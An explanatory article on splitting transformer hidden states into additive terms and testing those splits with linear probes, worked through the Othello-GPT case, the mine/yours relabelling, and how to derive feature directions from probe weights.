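# Splitting Transformer Representations into Additive Terms and Testing the Split with Linear Probes

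## Hidden states, sums and linear probes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, stores what it has computed about its input so far in vectors, which are long lists of numbers. An additive decomposition writes one of these vectors as a sum of simpler vectors, each belonging to something a person can name, such as a layer of the network, a property of the input, or the content of one square on a game board. This is useful in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, because if a vector really is such a sum, researchers can measure, remove or replace one term without changing the others. To test whether a vector splits this way, they usually start with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the vector as its input.

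### How a transformer builds its vectors

The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word in a language model, and can be a move in a model of a board game. The network turns each token into a starting vector, called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state, h, is its vector after a given layer. All hidden states in a model have the same number of entries, called the model's width. The small game model described below has a width of 512. The two language models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, have widths of 4,096 and 7,168.

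A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then outputs a weighted mix of vectors derived from them. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block handles one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, such as setting negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

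Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total the name residual stream. With e for the embedding, a for the output of an attention block and m for the output of an MLP block, the hidden state after layer k is

h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

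After eight layers, the hidden state is a sum of 17 vectors. Each attention block's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so with eight heads per layer one can split the same hidden state into 73 vectors, ignoring some constant offsets. These vectors still depend on one another. For example, the network computes m₂ as a nonlinear function of everything already in the stream.

Layer normalisation further complicates the split. Before a block takes its input from the stream, the network typically shifts the vector's entries so that they average zero, divides them by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. This is done to the block's copy of the vector, so it leaves the running sum intact but changes how much each part of the sum counts in the block's input. A part that contributes 2 to some entry contributes 0.2 after division by a spread of 10, but 0.1 if the spread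 is 20, and the spread depends on everything else in the vector. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because everything in it except the division by the spread can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, does the same. Researchers disagree about how much the additive architecture guarantees once normalisation is taken into account.

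Some recent models also no longer use a plain sum. The Kimi Team (2026) argues in *Attention Residuals* that adding every output with a weight of one makes hidden states grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. Their design uses learned weights on earlier outputs, and these weights vary with the input. The DeepSeek-V4 models carry four parallel streams per token and mix them at every layer. One can still write such a hidden state as a sum, but each earlier output is multiplied by factors that vary with the input.

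### Three kinds of sum

Most proposals for splitting a hidden state fit one template:

h = mean + one term per feature + remainder

The mean is the average hidden state over a chosen set of inputs. A feature is any property of the input that someone wants to track, such as what stands on square F5, and its term is a vector that depends only on the value of that property. The remainder is whatever the mean and the feature terms don't account for. Stated this loosely, the equation always holds, because the remainder can be any vector. It becomes a real claim once someone names the features, specifies how to compute their terms, and reports how large the remainder is.

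The running sum above splits h by the layer that added each part. In an ordinary transformer this split is exact by construction, so no experiment could refute it. But it does not assign meanings to the parts. The vector m₅ is whatever the fifth MLP block added, and it may carry information about thirty squares of a board at once.

One can also split h by averaging over factors of the input, such as the content of square D3 and the stage of the game. The term for "D3 empty" is the average hidden state over all positions in which D3 is empty, minus the overall mean. Every other value of each factor gets a term in the same way. Suppose that an entry of h rises by 2 between the early and the late game when D3 is empty, and by 6 when D3 is occupied. If the two cases are equally common, the terms for the stage of the game rise by 4, which is wrong in both cases. The discrepancy is an interaction,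 a part of h that depends on the two factors jointly and that separate terms cannot reproduce. Here too the equality holds by construction, provided the sum includes the interactions and the remainder. The hypothesis is that these are small enough to ignore. The terms also depend on the inputs used for the averages, so random games and expert games can give different terms.

A split into feature vectors is more ambitious. It takes the form

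h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on the present input. (A mean, where there is one, goes in as a constant vector.) Nothing in the architecture forces such a sum to exist. Of course, anyone can write a list of 512 numbers as a sum of 512 vectors, one per entry. The hypothesis is that there are directions which stay the same from input to input and which each correspond to something the network has computed.

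All of these splits can be valid for the same hidden state, but they divide it into different terms. For example, one layer may write parts of many features, and several layers may each contribute a little to the same feature.

### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from h, while the model itself stays fixed. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, stores the hidden states from one layer, pairs each with the correct label, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

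s = w · h + b

predicts the label. The dot product w · h means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The vector w is the probe's reading direction. For a label with several possible values the researcher fits one weight vector per value and takes the value with the highest score. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fit three per square of an Othello board, which for 64 squares comes to 192 directions.

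This example applies a probe to a toy hidden state with four entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5, 3). The label is the content of one square, and the constants are zero.

| Value | Weight vector w | w · h |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 1 |
| Black | (0.5, −1, 2, 0) | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| White | (1, 0, 2, −1) | 2 + 0 + 1 − 3 = 0 |

The probe predicts "black". Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, gives black about 84%, empty 11% and white 4%.

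Linear probes suit additive claims because a dot product distributes over a sum. If h is the mean plus some terms plus a remainder, the probe's score on h is the sum of its scores on those pieces. A probe for square F5 works when its score on the F5 term varies a lot with what is on that square and its scores on the other pieces stay small or cancel out. But the scores add up this way for any split, even a meaningless one. If we split the toy vector into (2, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 3), the weight vector for black scores 2 on the first piece and 1 on the second, which still adds up to 3. So if a probe works on h, we know the label can be read from the vector, but we don't know which sum, if any, the vector is made of.

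### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their hidden states. The idea is older than transformers. In the word vectors of earlier language models, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. Even then, the pattern was inconsistent. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also found 11 new papers that used the hypothesis by name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis is true to justify a method, which is one reason to test it.

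The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, looks false, because some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Counterexamples like this can't refute the weak version, that some features are directions. But the weak version also gives no reason to assume that the next feature, or the same feature in another model, will be a direction.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that the usual wording treats two claims as one. The first is that each feature takes up a single direction, and the second is that features combine by addition and get stronger by scaling. A circle of weekdays contradicts the first claim, but each weekday's vector could still be added to the vectors for everything else. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper, though he doubted that any of these definitions would last. The template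 above relies on this additive claim.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

This is hard to test cleanly on ordinary text because there is no agreed list of what a sentence's hidden state should contain. Board games such as Othello allow a cleaner test. Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board, starting with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares. Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every disc flanked in this way flips to the player's colour. For example, if black opens at D3, the white disc on D4 lies between D3 and the black disc on D5, so it turns black. A player who cannot flank any discs misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

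Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT solely to predict the next move in games of Othello. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a width of 512. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of squares. The input did not include the board or specify which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4.

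The model still learned to play legally. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opens at C4, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. A stricter measure is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that this total gradually rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

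Othello-GPT is useful for testing decompositions because a short program can replay the moves and give the exact contents of all 64 squares at every point in every game, with no manual labelling. Adding up the moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of a disc depends on every flip since it was placed. Because the rules are known, a researcher who alters the model's internal representation of the board can work out which moves should become legal. Neel Nanda, who showed that a linear probe can read the board if the labels are chosen well, warns in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Othello is far simpler than language and that the network is probably larger than the task requires. A method that works on Othello-GPT may therefore still fail on a language model, though failure on Othello-GPT is a good reason to doubt the method.

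### What to ask of a proposed sum

To test whether Othello-GPT's hidden state is a mean plus 64 terms, one per square, we can check whether a probe recovers each term on games that were not used to fit the probe.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier that sees only which player placed a disc where, and ignores all flips, correctly labels about 76% of Othello squares as black, white or empty. A probe on the hidden state has to beat that baseline before its accuracy is much evidence about the model. Nanda raises the concern that a probe may also compute the feature itself from simpler features, a risk that grows with the power of the probe.

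Even perfect accuracy from all 64 probes would not show that the terms add. The vector for a disc on D3 could change depending on what is on D4, which would make the proposed sum wrong, and the probes could still classify both squares correctly.

A probe can pick up a by-product that no later layer depends on, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the terms. To test that, one has to change a term in the middle of a run and see whether the predicted moves change to fit the new board.

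## Choosing what the probe should predict

A linear probe can fail because the hidden state lacks the information or because the researcher chose labels that don't match the way the model stores it. Othello-GPT is a well-documented case of the second problem. The first probes suggested that it had no linear representation of the board, but a small change to the labels brought the error rate below 1%.

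### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty, and trained linear and nonlinear probes on the hidden states after each of the eight layers. The nonlinear probes were small MLPs like the ones inside the transformer.

The linear probes mislabelled 20.4% of squares at the best layer and 23.1% at the worst. Always answering "empty" would mislabel 53%, but linear probes on a network with random weights mislabelled only 26.7% to 28.9%, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could read. The nonlinear probes' error on the trained network fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, while on the random network it stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. If they were right, no fixed vector would represent "black disc on F5", and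 a sum with one term per square could not describe the board representation.

Nanda found a different explanation by looking at individual neurons. One seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the same squares with the colours swapped on even moves. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. An absolute encoding of the board labels each disc as black or white, while a relative encoding labels it as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

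Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the relative labels on 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others. Accuracy was 90.9% at the earliest layer they report and peaked at 99.6% just before the last. A baseline that always picks the most common content for each square at each move number scores 61.8%. *How High Is 0.6?* later repeated the comparison on the same trained model with much less data.

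| Source | Labels | Probe | Error at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.4% |
| *How High Is 0.6?* | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.5% |
| *How High Is 0.6?* | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 10.8% |
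| *How High Is 0.6?* | Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 1.4% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either labelling into the other, but a linear probe trained to predict the absolute labels does little or no better than the 76% baseline that ignores flips.

### Why a linear probe cannot find the colour

Take one occupied square. Let r be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Write black as +1 and white as −1. The colour is then the product of r and t:

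| r | t | Colour = r × t |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (black to move) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (white to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | +1 (black to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white to move) | +1 (black) |

Suppose that the hidden state contains one term for r and one for t, and that everything else in it is unrelated to this disc's colour:

h = mean + r·u + t·v + remainder

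Here u and v are fixed vectors, so for predicting the colour, any linear probe on h reduces to a score of the form p·r + q·t + b, where p, q and b are fitted numbers.

If r and t are independent and each is +1 half the time, the colour has zero covariance with both. Its covariance with r is the average of r × t × r, which is the average of t, which is zero. The same argument works for t. A least-squares fit looks for the p, q and b that minimise the average squared error, and because all the cross terms average zero, that error is

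average of (rt − pr − qt − b)² = 1 + p² + q² + b²

The minimum is at p = q = b = 0, so the best linear fit predicts zero, halfway between black and white, for every disc and every hidden state.

A linear classifier can't get all four rows right either, even though it only needs each score to be on the correct side of a threshold. The scores p + q + b and −p − q + b would both have to be positive, so their sum, 2b, would be positive. The other two scores, p − q + b and −p + q + b, would both have to be negative, but their sum is also 2b, so this is impossible. A classifier can get three rows right. For example, the score r + t − 1 is positive only in the first row, so it gets only the last row wrong. Under these assumptions, a probe trained in the usual way, with softmax and cross-entropy loss, doesn't get even three rows right, because its loss is lowest when p and q are zero, which gives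 each colour a probability of 50%.

This predicts the disappointing scores quite well. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would score 47% plus half of 53%, or 73.5%. The linear probes with absolute labels scored between 74.5% and 79.6%. A score slightly above 73.5% is to be expected, partly because r isn't perfectly balanced. Each move adds a disc and flips at least one, so the player who has just moved tends to own more of the board. If 55% of discs belonged to that player, always naming that player's colour would raise the total to about 76%.

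A nonlinear probe can compute the product itself. The absolute value of r + t is 2 when the signs agree, which means black, and 0 when they differ, which means white. Two hidden units are enough to compute this absolute value, one for r + t and one for −r − t, each with negative values set to zero. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues had learned something like this. If so, their low error rate was evidence that the board could be recovered from h, but the nonlinearity was in the probe.

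The same cancellation affects terms computed by averaging. Among positions with a black disc on F5, r and t are both +1 in half and both −1 in the other half, so r·u and t·v average to zero, and the term for F5's colour vanishes even if u is large. Averaging instead over positions where the disc on F5 is mine gives u.

This argument assumes that h has no separate term for the product, but it could have one. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network, cites an observation by Marks that models commonly have a direction for the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. When the features are written as signs, the exclusive-or corresponds to their product. In the toy network, a linear probe could read both a feature and its exclusive-or with another feature, though the exclusive-or needed much larger weights. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee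 that a linear probe for colour will fail. The probe's failure on Othello-GPT is evidence that this model has no strong direction for absolute colour.

### Fitting odd and even moves separately

We can detect this problem without first guessing the right labels by keeping the labels black and white but fitting one probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Within each group t is constant, so the colour equals r in one group and −r in the other, and a linear probe can predict it in both.

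If the model uses a relative encoding, the odd-move and even-move probes should both work and have opposite weight vectors. If it uses an absolute encoding, both should work and their weight vectors should point the same way. If neither works, the problem is something other than a sign that flips with the turn. Nanda ran this test with four million games. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their weight vectors were nearly negatives of each other. With its black and white outputs swapped, the odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves, though less well in the corners. A single probe trained on all moves has to average the two opposite weight vectors, which nearly cancel.

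Cao and colleagues replay each game to work out whose turn it is. Odd and even moves don't always match black and white, because after a missed turn the same colour moves twice in a row and the pattern shifts for the rest of the game.

Even when relabelling succeeds, the model may also keep a second copy of the board in some other form. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a second linear copy. For each square, it fitted a probe that reached 99.4% accuracy, removed the probe's directions from the hidden states, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which the paper equates with random guessing among three labels. This is good evidence that the layer holds no second linear copy, but the test can't rule out a nonlinear one.

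Nanda and colleagues describe the original mistake as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. They also doubt that the line between linear and nonlinear representations is always sharp. For example, a network that computes gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. That neuron would represent distance nonlinearly but would linearly represent squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

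### Layers, moves, squares and games

The score also depends on which hidden states the probe reads, because different labels become readable at different depths. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9% right after it, since attention only has to pass on which squares have been played. Ownership becomes readable later because it depends on flips. Accuracy then levels off, and with layers numbered from 0 to 7, Cao and colleagues measured 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at layers 5, 6 and 7. By the same numbering, Nanda trained a probe at layer 6 and found that it also worked at layer 4 without retraining, but less well at layers 3 and 7. It is safest to fit a probe at every layer, choose one on validation data, and report its score on a third set of games.

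Probe results also depend on the move number. In the measurements of Cao and colleagues, the hidden state has a norm of about 300 at the first move, compared with 23 for all other moves. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, which makes the task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues set. An average over all moves also hides changes late in the game. The probes become less accurate, and Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30 the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. They couldn't tell whether the model skips parts of the board that it doesn't need, or has learned another route to legal moves because it struggles to compute the board.

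How long a square has been in its current state also affects the score. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate for squares that had changed very recently or very long ago than for those in between.

Each square usually gets its own probe, because ownership of F5 and ownership of A1 are different features and may have different directions. The mix of labels also differs between squares, and the four centre squares, for instance, are never empty. An average over 64 probes can hide a few bad ones, such as those for the corners in Nanda's transfer test, so it helps to report accuracy for each square.

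The split between training and test data is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues pooled their pairs of hidden state and label, then randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to validation. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one new disc and a few flipped ones, so the training data often contains a position nearly identical to one in the validation set. A probe can then score well partly because it was trained on other positions from the same game. Cao and colleagues instead assigned whole games to training, validation or test. A linear probe with relative labels still reached 99.37% on the test games, so the main result doesn't depend on this leak.

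It is harder to say how much the random split helped the nonlinear probes. *How High Is 0.6?*, which also splits by game, reports 89.2% accuracy for nonlinear probes on absolute labels, well below the 98.3% of Li and colleagues. But its probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, which alone could explain the gap.

Even separate games may not be independent samples. Cao and colleagues noticed that the file of games they used was sorted by opening moves and cut off at a size limit, so one of the four openings made up 10.8% of games instead of 25%. Their shuffling also reached only a small part of the file, so a new random seed mostly drew other games from the same part.

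### Labels that do not describe the board

A probe's label can be anything that a program can compute from the game. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to predict which discs the latest move had just flipped. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because, if a move flips two discs, a probe that answers "not flipped" for all 64 squares is right on 97% of them. So they used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. Their probe's F1 score rose from 75% at the earliest layer to 97% at its peak.

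This feature was unexpected because a transformer with eight layers can't loop through sixty moves and apply each one's flips in turn, as a program naturally would. A list of the contents of the 64 squares wouldn't include it either, because the current board alone doesn't determine which discs have just changed. So a decomposition into one term per square can get every square right and still leave readable information in the remainder.

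Cao and colleagues chose labels that describe moves. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without flanking anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. For examples, they took positions from 800 games and replaced the move played with an illegal one of each kind. The versions share all earlier moves and differ in one token, so the probe can't use the history to tell them apart. They read the layer 5 hidden state at that token and split the data by game.

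A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A second probe, which classified each move as legal or as one of three kinds of violation, was right 78% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It did worst on occupied squares, although that rule is the easiest for a person to check. Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves, so its hidden states for them are unlike any it normally produces. The probes may be detecting signs of unfamiliar input that differ between the three kinds of violation, without the model having a feature for each rule.

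Cao and colleagues also report that the directions for the three violations all point away from one another, which they interpret as consistent with each move being assigned to only one kind. This is weak evidence because they computed the directions by subtracting the average of the probe's four weight vectors from each one. The four resulting vectors add up to zero, so their dot products with one another must be negative on average, whatever the model has learned.

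They then tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples. Their detector uses the step length, which is the distance between the hidden states of two consecutive moves:

dₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares each step with the usual step at that point in legal games, and gives a high score to steps that are shorter than usual. It then takes the average score of the four steps starting at the suspect move and subtracts the average of the four before it.

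The AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing, and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. The steps in the internal codes of eight sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rebuild h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, were also measured. The best of the eight reached about 0.75. That score is probably slightly too high, because all eight were compared, and the best one picked, on the same 500 games.

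These results are above chance but far below the labelled probe's 0.94. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, the detector that used hidden states directly caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison. It can't identify which rule a move broke, and it needs the next three moves to classify the current one. The study shows a correlation between short steps and illegal moves, but does not establish whether changing the hidden state would make the model play illegal moves.

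### Doubts about probing

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) raises three objections to relying on probes. A probe may pick up accidental correlations between h and the label. Separate probes for separate squares don't show how the model organizes the information as a whole. They can therefore miss properties that a real model of the board should have, such as which squares are next to each other.

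Yuan and Søgaard instead compared models with one another. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Bart, T5 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. For several pairs, they fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to the other's, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their targets, which is 100% for vectors that point the same way and 0% for perpendicular ones. GPT-2 and Bart reached 93.1% on random games when the fit used matching positions, and 91.3% when the map was learned without being given the matches. In the examples they show from T5 and Mistral, the square represented most similarly to the predicted move was next to it on the board.

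This method needs no labels, so it can't fail in the way the black-and-white probes did. But similarity between two models doesn't show what they have in common. Because a model prepares its prediction in the final layer, two models that favour the same moves could have similar vectors there whether or not they track the board. The models compared were also weaker than the nearly perfect ones. They had trained on only 20,000 games, and with 20,000 random games their top predictions were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. The similarity scores also vary a lot. For Bart and T5 on championship games, similarity was 69.2% with matching positions supplied and 85.2% without, which is odd because the extra information should help. The results on neighbouring squares are relevant to the objection about spatial arrangement, but they come from a handful of example positions. The relative probes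 remain the stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether h contains a readable term for each square.

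## Fitting a probe and reading a direction from it

High accuracy shows that h contains information about the label, but a decomposition also needs a direction for each feature. The probe's weight vector, which many researchers use, can be the wrong choice. Two probes that both predict a label well can have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, and even a perfect probe's weight vector may not point in the direction h moves when the feature changes.

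### Four ways to get a direction

We fit the probe to n hidden states h from one layer, each with a label y. If the feature is either present or absent, y is +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. Σ is the covariance matrix of h, which lists how strongly each pair of entries of h varies together, and c is the vector of covariances between each entry of h and y.

| Method | What it minimises | Direction |
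|---|---|---|
| Least squares | average of (w · h + b − y)² | Σ⁻¹c |
| Ridge regression | the same average + (λ/n)‖w‖² | (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹c |
| Logistic regression | average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), with s = w · h + b | no formula; an optimiser searches for it |
| Difference of class means | nothing | μ₊ − μ₋ |

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, I is the identity matrix, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states with and without the feature.

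Least squares has an exact solution and no settings to tune, and no other linear probe has a lower average squared error on the training data. Least squares needs more hidden states than h has entries, because otherwise many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It has a single solution however few examples there are and often predicts new data better, but it requires choosing the penalty strength λ.

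Logistic regression is the usual choice for labels such as "mine" and "yours". It turns the score into a probability, and examples far on the correct side of the boundary barely affect the fit. When some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, no finite weights are best, because scaling up the weights of that boundary always lowers the loss. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, had this problem with all 148 visual concepts they studied, using 100 training images for each. The direction of the weights can still converge, but which direction it converges to depends on the optimiser.

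A penalty on the weights solves this. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used one for probes on two language models. They scaled each entry of h to unit variance so that the penalty applied equally to all entries. They then chose among eight penalties between 0.0001 and 1,000 by cross-validation, keeping all the hidden states from each question in the same fold.

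The difference of class means requires only two averages, which makes it stable when there are few examples. But it ignores how h varies within each class, so it usually predicts less accurately.

For a two-valued label, c is a multiple of μ₊ − μ₋, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues show in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). Least squares and the difference of means are therefore the two extremes of ridge regression. The direction is Σ⁻¹c when λ is zero and approaches c as λ grows. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a similar family, starting from the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

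The choice of method sometimes has little effect on the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means in a Llama and a Qwen language model. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

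### Centring softmax weights

A softmax probe with three labels has three weight vectors, but its predictions depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same vector u to all three adds u · h to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training without a penalty can therefore end at any of infinitely many equivalent sets of weights, so comparing the raw vectors can be misleading.

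In the toy probe for empty, black and white, the average of the three weight vectors is (0.17, −0.33, 1.33, 0). Subtracting it from each vector gives (−1.17, 0.33, −1.33, 1) for empty, (0.33, −0.67, 0.67, 0) for black and (0.83, 0.33, 0.67, −1) for white. All three scores fall by 1.33, so the probe still gives black a probability of about 84%. But the cosine similarity between the vectors for black and white drops from 0.80 to 0.33.

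It is best to centre the weights this way before comparing them. The centred vectors for one square always add up to zero, which tends to make the similarities between them negative, so negative values mean little. To compare ownership on two squares, one can instead use each square's "mine" vector minus its "yours" vector, which doesn't depend on the offset.

### Reading directions and writing directions

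A probe's reading direction, w, can differ from the feature's writing direction, the direction in which h moves when the feature changes. In the template for a sum of feature terms, the terms consist of writing directions.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the difference for brain recordings. In their simplest example, a heartbeat disturbs two sensors, and only one of them also picks up the brain signal:

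x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best readout is (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals the signal exactly. But if the signal rises by 1 and the noise stays the same, the recording moves by (1, 0), which is 45° away from the readout direction. The probe gives the second sensor as much weight as the first, although the second contains no signal, because subtracting it cancels the noise. In another example from the same paper, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

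The covariance matrix converts one direction into the other. For a single feature, the writing direction is

a = Σw / variance of (w · h)

If signal and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1). With w = (1, −1), the product Σw is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The score has a variance of 1, so a is also (1, 0), as expected. The vectors w and a point in the same direction when the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

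Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, where they knew the true writing direction. The raw weights of logistic regression correlated with that direction at 0.44 without a penalty and at 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

For a least-squares probe, w is Σ⁻¹c, so Σw is c. For a yes-or-no feature, the difference of class means therefore estimates the writing direction. Pahde and colleagues checked this in image classifiers by making pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. The change in the network's internal vector within each pair gave them the true writing direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three data sets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's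 weights were. As expected, the classifier's weights separated the two classes better.

The difference of means mixes in other features that tend to occur with the label. Othello discs in a line often flip together, so ownership of F5 is correlated with ownership of nearby squares. Let r₁ and r₂ be ownership of two squares, each +1 or −1 equally often, with a correlation of 0.4. If h = r₁u₁ + r₂u₂, half the difference of means for the first square is u₁ + 0.4u₂, which includes part of the second square's term. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and of length 1, a least-squares probe for r₁ returns exactly u₁. Regressing h on the labels of all squares at once also avoids this mixing, provided the list of features is complete.

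A difference between two classes also does not necessarily give a direction that works for every input. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from step-by-step answers and copied each into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the copy made the answer correct and "failed" otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes separated the two classes on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks. They used class means instead of probe weights for interventions, citing Haufe and colleagues' argument. Setting the hidden state's direction to that of the recovering mean minus half the failed mean raised accuracy from 46% to 85%.

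But each of these directions came from the question's own hidden states, sorted using the answer key. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The result shows that useful directions exist for individual questions, but it does not support a single "correct answer" term in the sum.

### Why unpenalised probes favour quiet directions

Sampling noise can also make the weights of a least-squares probe misleading. To see why, we can centre h and the target and rotate the coordinates of h to its principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The squared error then has no cross terms between these directions, so we can find each weight separately.

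Let z be the coordinate of h along one principal component and f the target. The ridge weight minimises the sum over n examples of (wz − f)², plus λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w × (sum of z²) + λw = sum of zf

and dividing by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

With no penalty, the weight is the covariance of z and f divided by the variance of z.

Now suppose that z has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample their covariance still won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is the standard deviation of z times that of f, divided by √n, so the typical least-squares weight is

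standard deviation of f / (standard deviation of z × √n)

The quieter the direction, the larger this accidental weight. With 8,000 examples and a target of unit variance, the numbers are:

| Standard deviation of z | Typical weight, λ = 0 | Typical weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.000009 |

For comparison, a direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the target has a least-squares weight of 0.5. If the probe combines this direction with a single quiet one of weight 11, its weight vector is 87° away from the informative direction. The predictions barely change, because the quiet direction contributes only 11 × 0.001 = 0.011 to a typical score. Accuracy can therefore stay high while the direction becomes nearly meaningless. (With thousands of such directions, the small errors do add up on new data.)

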